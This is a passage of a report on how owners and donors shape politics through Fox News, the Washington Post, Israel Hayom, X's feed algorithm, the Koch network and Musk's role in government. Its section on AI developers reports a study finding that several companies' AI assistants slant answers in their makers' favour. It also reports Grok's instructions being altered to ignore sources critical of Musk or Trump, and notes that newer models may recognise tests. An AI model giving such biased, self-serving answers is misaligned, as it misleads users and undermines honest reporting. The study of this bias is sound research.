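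Martin and Yurukoglu estimated that if Fox News, Murdoch's conservative cable channel, had moved to the centre in 2008, the average person would have watched it for about 95 minutes a week instead of about 60. Its slant therefore reduced its audience, but may not have reduced its profit, because cable companies pay more for a channel that differs from the others. By then Fox was also slightly further right than the position that would have won Republicans the most votes. Moving even further right would have driven away more of the people it could still persuade.

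Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought the Washington Post in 2013 and left its political coverage largely alone for a decade. In October 2024, days before the presidential election, he stopped the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris. More than 250,000 people, about a tenth of its digital subscribers, cancelled. In February 2025 he announced that the opinion pages would promote personal liberties and free markets, and the opinion editor resigned. A year later the Post laid off about a third of its staff. The paper lost around $100 million in 2024, which Bezos can easily afford, but it now has fewer readers and reporters than when he began to change it.

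David Ellison took over Paramount with much of the money coming from his father Larry, the founder of Oracle, which rents computing power to AI developers. Two months later, Paramount bought *The Free Press*, an opinion and news site, for about $150 million and made its founder, Bari Weiss, editor-in-chief of CBS News. In December 2025, shortly before it was due to air, she withdrew a *60 Minutes* report on migrants whom the US had deported to a prison in El Salvador. She said the report was not ready, but its correspondent told colleagues that the decision was political. It ran a month later with some additions. Anderson Cooper, one of the programme's best-known correspondents, has since left.

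Reporters and editors also resigned from the Las Vegas Review-Journal after Adelson bought it in 2015 and limited how they could cover his own affairs, according to Archer and Clinton. An outlet that loses its best reporters is less able to persuade people who don't already agree with it, though an owner who wants different staff anyway may not mind.

### Fox News and American elections

The best evidence that an outlet can move votes comes from the way Fox News spread across the United States. Murdoch launched it in October 1996, and over the next few years a town's access depended largely on when its cable company agreed to carry the channel. Neighbouring towns with similar politics often had different cable companies. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared 9,256 towns and found that between 1996 and 2000 the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4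 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox than in those that didn't. They estimated the effect at about 200,000 votes nationwide. George W. Bush won the 2000 election by carrying Florida, where his margin was 537 votes.

The persuasion rate is the number of votes gained divided by the number of extra viewers who were not already Republicans. Suppose Fox arrives in a town and raises the Republican vote by half a percentage point. If 15% of residents start watching and half of them would not otherwise have voted Republican, Fox has persuaded 0.5% of residents out of a possible 7.5%, a rate of about 7%. If only 4% of residents count as viewers, the same half-point gain implies a rate of 25%.

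The estimated persuasion rate depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. When DellaVigna and Kaplan counted anyone who remembered watching Fox in the past week, they got 3% to 8%. When they counted only people who had recorded at least half an hour of viewing in a diary, they got 11% to 28%. In a later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, they gave a main estimate of 4% to 8%. Even the lowest of these figures is more than ten times the 0.26% persuasion rate for campaign contact near a general election. But a Fox viewer might have watched for years, whereas the campaign experiments usually tested one letter or visit.

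Martin and Yurukoglu later found that nearly 40% of the towns the original study had classified as lacking Fox could get it. With better data, the estimate fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points, still enough to have changed the result in 2000.

Almost every cable subscriber could get Fox News by 2008, so Martin and Yurukoglu compared viewers by its channel number instead of its availability. People watch more of a channel at position 25 than at 65, and Fox's position mostly depended on which slots were free when it arrived. A typical improvement in position led people to watch about 2.5 more minutes a week, which raised the Republican vote among them by 0.3 percentage points. Fox's cable position did not predict how an area had voted before Fox existed. It also did not predict how much Fox local satellite customers watched, as expected, because satellite services ordered their channels differently.

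Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people choose channels close to their own views, and their views gradually move towards those of the channels they watch. The model implies that without Fox on cable, the Republican share of the vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008.

The last figure is hard to believe. It implies that John McCain, who won 45.7% of the vote in 2008, would have won about 39% without Fox, close to Barry Goldwater's share in his landslide defeat of 1964. The model extrapolates from a few extra minutes of viewing to the whole audience, and it leaves out talk radio and other conservative media that would have attracted many of the same people. The growth in Fox's effect is easier to accept than its size, because the audience roughly doubled between 2000 and 2008 and the channel moved further right.

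The same model gives a rough estimate for one owner of several channels. If a single company had controlled CNN, Fox and MSNBC in 2008 and cared only about votes, not profit, the Republican vote share would have been 29 points higher with the most helpful slant than with the most harmful one. This is an upper limit, and the model already seems to exaggerate.

CNN had the most potential influence of the three because its audience was large and broad. In February 2026, Paramount agreed to buy CNN's parent company, Warner Bros. Discovery, which would put CNN and CBS News under the same family's control. However, cable audiences are much smaller than in 2008, and viewers who dislike a change at CNN have many more alternatives.

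### Do the effects last?

In September 2020 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, whose research on campaign contact appears earlier, paid regular Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week. After a month, these viewers were more likely than a control group that had kept its usual habits to support voting by mail, for example, and less likely to believe that electing Joe Biden would lead to more attacks on police. Most of them were strong Republicans, so television news can evidently change the views of partisan viewers.

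When the payments ended, most of the viewers went back to Fox, and two months later the differences had largely disappeared. The effects of early campaign advertising faded in a similar way. But an owner doesn't have to pay people to watch, and can repeat the message every day. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox's effect on votes was no smaller in 2004 than in 2000. The two results are consistent if television persuades people for as long as they keep watching.

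Silvio Berlusconi's television channels in Italy seem to have had a longer effect. He launched the first in 1980, bought two rivals between 1982 and 1984, and later named the group Mediaset. When judges ordered the seizure of its transmitters in 1984 for broadcasting nationally without permission, the government of his political ally Bettino Craxi legalized the broadcasts by decree. The channels reached about half of Italians in 1985 and nearly all by 1990. Berlusconi founded a party in December 1993 and won the general election three months later.

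*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) compares Italian towns that could receive Silvio Berlusconi's Mediaset channels before 1985 with towns that got them later, using differences in signal strength caused by hills and other terrain. Berlusconi's party won about one percentage point more of the vote in the early towns in 1994, and the gap lasted through five elections until 2008. This figure measures the effect of only a few extra years of access, so the total effect of his television may have been much larger.

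Mediaset showed no news until 1991, so its early broadcasts can't have contained conventional political messages. Durante and colleagues found that people who had watched Mediaset as children later did worse on reading and arithmetic tests and took less interest in politics, which may have made them more open to Berlusconi's simple language. People who were already over 55 grew attached to the channels and later watched their news, which favoured him. The effect was close to 10 points in both age groups.

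No one could have planned all this in 1980, and Berlusconi's associates say he had no intention of entering politics until 1992 or 1993. For someone trying to buy influence, his case shows the advantage of owning a network before a political opportunity arises. He already had a national audience when the old parties collapsed in a corruption scandal, and a rival who started building a network then would have been years too late.

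### A free newspaper for Netanyahu

Adelson created *Israel Hayom* for an openly political purpose. Al-Monitor's *Israel debates Sheldon Adelson’s media, political heritage* (2021) reports that after his first term as prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu often told his media team, "If you don’t control a newspaper, you can’t really rule." Netanyahu believed the left controlled the Israeli press, and he worked hard to find backers for an alternative. Adelson launched the paper in 2007 and distributed it for free, and within a few years it was the most widely read in the country.

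Grossman, Margalit and Mitts (2020), in *Media Ownership as Political Investment*, used data on how many people in each area saw the newspaper to study its effect on elections. They concluded that it won a significant number of votes for the right, mainly for Netanyahu's Likud party. Its effect is harder to isolate than Fox's because people choose whether to pick up a free newspaper, and a town already moving right may well contain more people who want to read this one. Grossman and colleagues acknowledge that Israel's rightward shift had many causes.

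The paper was about 20 months old when Netanyahu returned to power in March 2009. It probably did more to keep him in power over the following decade than to return him to it. Even so, he was out of office for 18 months in 2021 and 2022, while the Adelson family still owned the paper.

Jews for Justice for Palestinians' *Adelson's Legacy* estimates the cost at about $25 million a year, or more than $300 million over 13 years. It is an opinion piece by critics of Adelson, but leaked accounts show losses of about $190 million in the first seven years, which suggests a similar annual figure. Israel had about 5.9 million eligible voters in 2015, so Adelson was spending a little over $4 per voter each year.

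Good Authority's *Rich people who own newspapers can shift elections. Israel shows how* (2022) asks whether a paper like *Israel Hayom* could shift votes in an American swing state. At Adelson's rate per eligible voter, such a paper would cost about $42 million a year in Pennsylvania, which has around 10 million eligible voters. Crypto super PACs spent about that much on Ohio's Senate race in 2024, and more there in 2026. But a free newspaper in Pennsylvania in 2026 would probably struggle to find as many readers as *Israel Hayom*, which started when many commuters still read on paper and served a small country where most people share a few national news sources.

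### Musk and the feed on X

The owner of a social media platform can change what people see without hiring an editor, by changing the software that ranks posts. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following summer. He dismissed most of the staff within months and restored many banned accounts, including Trump's. The newsletter Platformer reported that in February 2023, after a post by President Biden drew more views than one of Musk's, engineers worked overnight to make the software show Musk's posts to far more people.

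Many advertisers left, and Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Most users stayed, with 23% of American adults saying in surveys that they used the platform in 2021 and 21% in 2025.

In summer 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, in which software selects and orders posts, and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's cooperation. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

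About a quarter of these people had been using the chronological feed. The researchers switched some of them to the algorithm, and they became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president. But they did not become more likely to call themselves Republicans, or more hostile to the other party. The researchers did not measure votes.

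Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm changes whom people follow. The algorithm showed more posts from conservative activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow some of those activists, and would still see their posts if they later returned to a chronological feed.

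During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. This changed how much political content those users saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. They had used the algorithmic feed for years, so removing it may have come too late to undo its effects. The results therefore do not show that feed algorithms are politically harmless.

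Other possible explanations are that people who had chosen a chronological feed may respond differently from everyone else, and that Meta's algorithm may have had less political slant than X's. The effects on X seem to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats.

The experiment also can't show how much of this was Musk's doing. It took place months after he bought the company and a year before he endorsed Trump. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, under different owners. Gauthier and colleagues do show that a ranking system can shift opinions in less than two months. A new owner can change such a system at any time without telling anyone.

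If the algorithm shifted an opinion by five points among Americans who use X, about a fifth of adults, national opinion would move by one point. The effect on votes would probably be smaller, since party loyalty did not change in the experiment, but it could still matter in a close election. However, most users were already on the algorithmic feed in 2023, so much of the effect may have happened before the experiment began.

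The Ellisons' interests now include an online platform. In January 2026 a group of investors led by Oracle, the fund Silver Lake and the Emirati company MGX took control of TikTok's American business, because US law required its Chinese owner to give up control. Oracle oversees the security of the recommendation algorithm, which the new company is retraining on American users' data. Within days some users accused the new owners of suppressing political videos, and the company blamed a power failure at a data centre. Without an experiment like the one on X, outsiders can't easily tell whether such problems come from a biased algorithm or a technical fault.

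### Media that AI developers own

Some AI developers already own news outlets or online platforms. Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X in March 2025. OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about the technology industry, in April 2026. It placed the show under the executive who runs its political strategy, but promised that the hosts would keep editorial control. The show's audience is small but includes many investors and executives. OpenAI also pays publishers such as News Corporation to use their articles. This gives those publishers a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, though there is little sign so far that the payments have affected coverage.

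AI assistants may matter more than news outlets and platforms. Many people now ask an assistant about the news instead of reading it, and the developer decides how the assistant is trained and instructed. The developer doesn't need to buy anything or wait for regulatory approval, and a change to an assistant's standing instructions can reach every user within hours. In 2025, an xAI executive acknowledged that someone had changed the instructions for its assistant, Grok, to make it disregard sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation.

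Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether AI assistants favour the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and used 25 prompts to ask 21 of those companies' models about the stories. With some prompts they asked whether a story was accurate, and with others what it said about the company or its chief executive. They then used other AI models to score how favourable each answer was to the company in the story.

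Some models give favourable answers about every company, and some scandals are worse than others, so a simple average would be misleading. Finke and Casper estimated how much more favourable a company's models were to it than one would expect from those models' answers about other companies and from other models' answers about the same stories. A score of 1 would mean that the models' answers always defended the company and always condemned its rivals, and 0 would mean no favouritism.

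| Company | Favouritism score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance. The scores are small, but a useful assistant can't score close to 1, and a large bias would be easy to spot. In one answer, a DeepSeek model denied that an accusation against DeepSeek was a reason to regulate the company more. No single user could tell from such an answer whether the model was biased, since it might have defended any company the same way.

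The experiment does not show why the models behave like this. A company might have trained its model to protect it, or might have trained the model on text by employees who think well of their employer. In its published guidelines, Anthropic tells its model, Claude, to be even-handed on political subjects but also to be careful about harming the company's reputation. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could have developed the tendency by itself. The newest models from the four companies showed the least favouritism, which may mean that the problem is shrinking or that these models are better at recognising a test.

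Finke and Casper did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinion. They cite other studies in which AI systems persuaded people more effectively than humans, including skilled persuaders with a financial incentive, so a developer that deliberately used its assistant for politics might have a strong effect. It would also take a serious commercial risk, because researchers can repeat this kind of test at any time and users who distrust one assistant can quickly switch to another. The danger would be greater if one developer had most of the users, or if several developers wanted the same policy and their assistants all favored it.

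### Outlets compared with advertising

Fox News allows a rough comparison with the cost of campaigning. The channel reportedly lost $80 million to $90 million a year at first, or about $340 million by the 2000 election. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated its effect at 200,000 votes, while Martin and Yurukoglu's estimate of 0.46 points would be about 480,000. The other rows use results from the campaign spending section, with 300,000 voters in the House race and a cost of $1 per contact.

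| Method | Cost per vote gained |
|---|---|
| Late contact in a general election | About $770 |
| Extra spending in a close House race | $230 to $3,500 |
| Fox News, 1996–2000 | $700 to $1,700 |

All these figures are very uncertain, but nothing here suggests that Fox was a bargain at first. It became one in the following decade, when it earned hundreds of millions of dollars a year and Murdoch no longer had to pay for whatever votes it won. A campaign has to buy its advertising again for each election.

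Most attempts to copy Fox's success have failed. Air America, a liberal radio network, started in 2004, went bankrupt two years later and closed in 2010. Qatar's Al Jazeera spent around $500 million to buy an American cable channel in 2013 and shut it in 2016 because hardly anyone watched. A fair estimate of the price of influence would include these losses.

Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion, far more than any of the other purchases cost and more than three times all political advertising spending in the record 2026 cycle. When xAI bought the platform, the deal valued it at $33 billion after debt, but Musk controlled both companies, so that figure is weak evidence of what an outside buyer would have paid. Twitter looks like a very expensive way to win votes, but Musk also got other things from it, such as data for training AI models and a large audience for his own posts.

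An outlet can also be useful to its owner between elections. Officials may treat the owner more carefully than a donor because they can't be sure what the outlet will publish next. The audience may also trust a newspaper or an AI assistant more than an advertisement that names its sponsor. Both advantages weaken once people see the outlet as a political tool, as the subscription cancellations at the Washington Post show.

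Jackson and Woolley warn that economic trends in media and technology are further weakening already struggling sources of trustworthy information. Struggling outlets are cheaper to buy, but they also have fewer readers to influence. Fox News took four years to measurably affect a presidential election, and Berlusconi took fourteen to win office using his television channels. An AI company that wanted results within a year or two would therefore need an outlet that many people still use. The company's own AI assistant might already be the largest one available to it.

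## Long-term donors and direct alliances with political leaders

Some of the most successful political donors paid for research institutes, student societies and activist groups that kept working for decades, whoever was in office, rather than concentrating on winning particular elections. Other donors have given one leader enormous support and joined the government within months.

### How the Koch network grew

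Charles and David Koch, brothers who owned most of a large oil and chemicals company, wanted lower taxes, weaker unions and far less regulation. *The Koch Effect* (Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez, 2016) describes how they spent almost forty years building organisations to pursue these goals.

The Kochs began by backing policy research, supporting the libertarian Cato Institute from its start in 1977 and a policy centre at George Mason University from 1980. In 1980 David also ran for vice president on the Libertarian ticket, which won about 1% of the vote. The brothers then gave up on third parties, and in 1984 they started a lobbying group. In 2003 they began inviting other rich conservatives to seminars twice a year. The first drew 13 people, but later ones drew more than 400, and guests pledged just under $300 million in 2014.

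Americans for Prosperity, a nonprofit that the Kochs set up in 2004, did much of the work. It lobbies, advertises and organises volunteers between elections as well as during them. It had a paid director in 19 states by the end of 2007 and in 34 by 2015. By then the whole network had 1,200 full-time staff, about three and a half times as many as the Republican Party's main national committees.

Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez think the Koch network's influence depended heavily on its staff's careers in Republican politics. They traced 58 state directors of Americans for Prosperity, part of the network, in its first 15 states. Two-thirds had already worked for Republican campaigns or officeholders, and almost a third later took such jobs. In November 2014, for example, Andrew Ogles helped Republicans win a huge majority in Tennessee's legislature. He then became the group's state director and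 fought the Republican governor's plan to expand public health insurance for people on low incomes. The governor was popular and had the support of hospitals and the state chamber of commerce. Ogles aimed radio advertisements and canvassers at some of the legislators he had just helped to elect, and the plan soon failed.

The best statistical evidence concerns state laws that restricted public-sector unions in 2011. Twelve of the 29 states where Americans for Prosperity had a paid director passed such a law, compared with three of the other 22 (the count seems to include Washington, D.C.). After adjusting for party control, union membership and unemployment, Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez estimated that a paid director raised the chance of passage by 28 percentage points. Public support for the restrictions made no difference. But Americans for Prosperity chose where to open offices, and it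 may have preferred states where these laws already had a good chance of passing. Other business groups also wanted the laws.

The network's campaign against the Export-Import Bank is a better test, because most large companies were on the other side. The bank is a federal agency that guarantees loans to foreign buyers of American goods such as Boeing's aircraft. The Cato Institute called for an end to these subsidies in 1980, but few people in Congress took notice for thirty years. Sympathetic Republicans arrived after the 2010 elections, and in 2012 groups with Koch grants tried to close the bank but lost by a wide margin. Americans for Prosperity then campaigned in the districts of House Republicans, and Congress let the bank's lending powers lapse from June to December 2015, which stopped new lending for about five months. In 2019 Congress renewed those powers for seven years.

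Left-wing donors built their own network, the Democracy Alliance, in 2005. It directed about $69 million to its recommended groups in 2013. *When Political Mega-Donors Join Forces* (Hertel-Fernandez, Skocpol and Sclar, 2018) argues that it achieved less than the Koch network because it spread its money across many separate groups, mostly in Washington, while the Kochs controlled one organisation with state branches. This is plausible, but the Koch seminars also raised about four times as much.

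The Koch network could not choose the Republican leader either. It declined to back Donald Trump in 2016 and opposed his tariffs. Its super PAC later spent tens of millions of dollars supporting Nikki Haley against him for the 2024 nomination, but she won only Vermont and Washington, D.C.

### Model bills and conservative judges

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which conservative activists founded in 1973, brings state legislators and companies together to write model bills. For his book *State Capture* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez compared the text of these bills with state laws and found many close copies. Copying was most common among inexperienced legislators and in states where members had little staff and met for only part of the year. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying would predict this pattern, because a finished bill with supporting research saves such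 legislators weeks of work.

Once the members are in place, a bill can spread fast. In 2005 Florida broadened the right to use deadly force in self-defence, and ALEC adopted a model bill based on the law. More than a dozen other states passed similar laws within two years. ALEC has usually spent less than $10 million a year, far less than one competitive Senate race costs, but by 2005 it had been recruiting legislators for three decades. Its corporate members were also easily scared off. Dozens left in 2012, after a man in Florida shot dead an unarmed teenager, Trayvon Martin, and the self-defence law became notorious.

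Donors who wanted more conservative courts wasted much of their early money. Steven Teles writes in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) that businesses in the 1970s funded regional law firms to oppose environmental and consumer groups in court. The firms mostly repeated arguments their donors were already making, attracted few outstanding lawyers and won little. A critical report in 1980 persuaded some foundations that they needed to win over elite law schools first.

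The John M. Olin Foundation spent about $68 million on teaching and research in law and economics, a field whose scholars judge legal rules partly by their costs and tend to favour less regulation. Foundations also supported the Federalist Society, which students at Yale and Chicago started in 1982. The society holds debates and conferences where conservative students meet professors, judges and government lawyers who may later hire them. It does not bring lawsuits or endorse judges. Teles credits the donors with patience because they backed people they trusted and did not demand quick, measurable results.

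By 1989 one of the society's founders was working in the White House, helping to choose judges. But conservatives did not have a secure majority on the Supreme Court until 2020, and *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that many of them most wanted to overturn, survived until 2022. That majority also depended on luck. Trump filled three seats in his first term, including one that was open only because Senate Republicans had refused to consider President Obama's nominee.

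Training people who already had power worked much faster. From 1976 the law professor Henry Manne ran short economics courses for judges, often at resorts, and about 40% of federal judges had attended by 1990. Economists compared judges' rulings before and after the course and found that attendees became more likely to rule against regulators. Judges chose whether to attend, but the change came after they went, so differences in who signed up can't easily explain it.

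### AI money in policy institutes

Donors with an interest in AI have already tried to speed up this process. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave Georgetown University $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Most of the couple's fortune comes from Facebook, although Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. CSET hired researchers with government experience, some of whom studied how to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Several CSET researchers joined the Biden administration in 2021, and in October 2022 the US imposed broad controls on chip exports. National security officials had their own reasons to want the controls, but CSET had supplied the staff and detailed research they needed.

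The foundation's money also went to the RAND Corporation, a large research institute. Politico reported in 2023 that RAND staff had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to tell the government about their most powerful models. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Friendly officials can therefore help an institute get a policy adopted quickly, but its opponents may reverse it just as quickly.

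AI companies have paid for policy staff more directly. In 2023 OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped to fund fellowships that placed AI specialists in Senate offices. The American Association for the Advancement of Science ran the programme and said the companies had no say in who went where. Fellows may bring expertise that an office lacks, but companies can benefit from choosing which kinds of expertise to fund, even if they never speak to a fellow.

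Far more money may follow. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation held a stake in the company worth around $130 billion. CSET's founding grant was about 0.04% of that. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Charities can't support candidates, but they can pay for research, fellowships and training. Donors who want strict AI rules can use these methods as easily as donors who want none.

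### What money can speed up

The table shows how long some of these efforts took. Other people and events contributed to each result.

| Organisation | Started | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2019 | Controls on chip exports, 2022 | Under 4 |
| Americans for Prosperity | 2004 | State laws against public-sector unions, 2011 | 7 |
| Federalist Society | 1982 | A founder helps choose judges, 1989 | 7 |
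| Cato Institute | 1977 | Export-Import Bank's lending lapses, 2015 | 38 |
| Federalist Society | 1982 | Supreme Court overturns *Roe v. Wade*, 2022 | 40 |

A rich donor can hire established experts, open offices in twenty states at once and pay for as much drafting as they want. Money does much less to speed up the career of a 25-year-old fellow, who may need ten or fifteen years to become a committee's staff director and usually longer to become a senior judge. Officials also learn whom to trust by seeing whose advice turns out well, and nobody can pay to make that happen sooner.

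A newcomer who wants influence quickly would do better to support an institution that already has a reputation. In 2021 the manufacturer Barre Seid gave a company worth about $1.6 billion to a trust run by Leonard Leo, long a leading figure in the Federalist Society. The gift was far larger than any made to the early conservative legal movement, and Leo could use it at once because he already had the contacts. However, a donor who supports an established institution depends on the views of people who were there first, and some of them may leave if it starts promoting the donor's products.

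### Does policy already follow the rich?

If decades of such giving had worked, policy should follow what rich Americans want more closely than what everyone else wants, and *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, reported that it does. Gilens had collected 1,779 proposals that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, estimated support for each among people with low, middle and high incomes, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. When four in five high-income people favoured a change, it happened about 45% of the time, compared with 18% when one in five did. The views of middle-income people had almost no effect after adjustment for those of high-income people and interest groups.

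Gilens and Page defined their "high-income" group by the 90th percentile of family income. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, puts that at just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, would earn together. Billionaires may well have far more influence than these families, but the data contain almost nothing about them.

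High-income and middle-income people also mostly agree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same data in *When do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of the two groups wanted the same thing on 89.6% of the proposals. On the other 185, the high-income group got its way 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The high-income group was more successful at getting changes made, as the government adopted 37% of the proposals only the high-income majority favoured, compared with 26% of those only the middle-income majority favoured.

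When two groups' views are this similar, it is hard to tell statistically which group officials are following. Bashir (2015) argued that Gilens and Page's model therefore tends to greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Gilens replied in *Simulating representation* that he had re-estimated the margins of error with 2,000 random resamples of the data and got nearly identical results. His check shows that the original margins of error were about right, but it can't rule out a bias that affects every resample.

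Agreement between the groups also does not show who has influence. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, points out that people can get the policies they want because someone more powerful happens to want them too.

Enns makes a newer criticism. To separate the groups, Gilens had looked only at proposals on which their support differed by more than ten points. Enns found that this choice can hide the influence of poorer people through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when someone combines the parts. These four invented proposals show how:

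| | Low-income support | High-income support | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income people keener | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| High-income people keener | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| Low-income people keener | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Low-income people keener | 80% | 60% | 35% |

Within each pair, the proposal with 30 points more support from both groups is ten points more likely to be adopted. Across all four proposals, however, the fitted chance of adoption does not change with low-income support, but rises four points for every ten points of high-income support. Someone who looked only at the combined data would conclude that officials ignored the poor.

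But the same example also suggests that the rich have an advantage. Two of the proposals have 50% support among low-income people, and the one that high-income people like more is much more likely to pass. Enns found this pattern in the real data too. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), an exchange on his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether the pattern didn't leave the usual conclusion, that richer people have more influence, largely intact. Enns replied that officials don't have such detailed polling and would have no reason to act on the gap between two groups. He concluded that something else must cause the pattern, though nobody has yet shown what it is.

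The claim that ordinary Americans have no influence now looks too strong, and this method has not tested whether very rich people have a great deal. The data also include only proposals that pollsters thought worth asking about. A network may change policy before any pollster asks about it, by getting an obscure bank onto the agenda or keeping a new tax off it.

### Elon Musk in government

Musk gained influence much faster. He endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024 and spent roughly $290 million on that year's elections, most of it through his own super PAC. A week after winning, Trump chose Musk to help lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new body for cutting federal spending and staff. DOGE began work on 20 January 2025, about six months after the endorsement.

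A leader who thinks a donor helped, or who wants the donor's help next time, has a reason to reward them even if the money didn't change the result. Musk's money may not have decided the election, since Trump won every closely contested state and advertising has small effects in presidential races.

In government, Musk's staff gained access to payment and personnel systems across many agencies and helped close most of the US Agency for International Development within weeks. Trump's budget director also wanted a smaller government, so some cuts would have happened anyway, but that closure probably would not have happened so fast. Musk had far less success with the overall budget. Before the election, he had suggested that he could save $2 trillion, but federal spending rose in the 2025 fiscal year.

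Musk also tried to influence a court. He and groups he funded spent more than $20 million supporting Brad Schimel, the conservative candidate for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, and he personally handed out two $1 million cheques at a rally. On 1 April 2025 Schimel lost by ten points in a state that Trump had won five months earlier. Campaign contact seems to work best when the ballot does not list parties, as was the case here. But both sides spent heavily, the race was national news, and Democrats made Musk the main subject of their campaign. Schimel might have lost even without Musk's involvement, but his opponent would probably have been less well funded.

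Musk left the government at the end of May and attacked the president's tax and spending bill days later. On 5 June Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Tesla lost about $150 billion in market value that day, roughly 500 times what Musk had spent on the 2024 elections. Trump also withdrew the nomination of Musk's ally Jared Isaacman to run NASA, and signed the bill on 4 July without the changes Musk wanted.

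The threat to the contracts had little effect. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided that the Defense Department and NASA could not do without most of them. On 27 June, three weeks after the quarrel, Musk gave $5 million to each of three Republican super PACs, including Trump's own. Trump nominated Isaacman again in November, and Musk went on to give $486 million to super PACs in the 2026 cycle. Both men had reasons to reconcile that had nothing to do with donations, so it is hard to know how much the donations improved their relationship.

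### What AI executives gave Trump

Musk was back beside the president on 29 September 2026, at a White House lunch for technology executives that led to a voluntary agreement on AI safety. According to *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026), the advocacy group Public Citizen calculated that the guests, their families and their companies had given $227 million to Trump's campaign, super PAC, inauguration and favourite projects. That total included $105 million from Musk, $23 million each from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai, and $1 million from Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

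Public Citizen included money that companies paid to settle lawsuits Trump had brought against them, which is not a donation in the ordinary sense. Meta and Google's YouTube each agreed in 2025 to pay about $25 million over the suspension of his accounts, and $22 million of each settlement went to a project of his. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, a tracker of federal election contributions, counts only $42 million from the AI industry to Trump in the 2026 cycle, out of more than $207 million to all recipients.

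Dayen calls the agreement toothless because it relies on the companies' own internal controls and gives the government no role. He sees the lunch as an example of economic power turning into political power. The companies got terms they liked, which Zuckerberg largely devised. But Huang, his main helper, sat just as close to the president despite having given less than a twentieth as much as Zuckerberg. Huang runs the company whose chips everyone in the room needed, and would surely have been invited whatever he had given.

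In July 2024, Trump's party promised to repeal Biden's AI order, months before most AI companies gave to his inauguration, so those gifts can't have caused the promise. It is harder to tell whether gifts influenced later decisions. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chips to China without a licence. It reversed course in July, after Huang had lobbied Trump in person, and in August it asked for 15% of the revenue from those sales. Trump may have accepted Huang's argument that China should depend on American chips, or he may have wanted the money for the Treasury. Nvidia's gifts may have made the meetings friendlier, but they didn't prevent the original restriction.

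Nearly every large AI company donated, so there are few non-donors to compare them with. If they all gave for fear of being the only one that hadn't, the gifts may have bought protection instead of new policies. A donor who pays to avoid punishment has less influence over the leader than the leader has over the donor.

### What happens when a leader turns against a company

A political leader can protect a wealthy ally only while the leader stays in power and on good terms with the ally. In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man and was funding opposition parties. Police arrested him that October, he spent ten years in prison, and a state company took over most of his oil business. American courts make such an outcome much less likely, but a president can still seriously harm a company before a court decides whether the president's actions were legal.

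The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's Claude models, and the company wanted assurances that the military would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Officials refused any restrictions beyond the law. On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for firms that might let a foreign enemy sabotage military systems. Under that designation, contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

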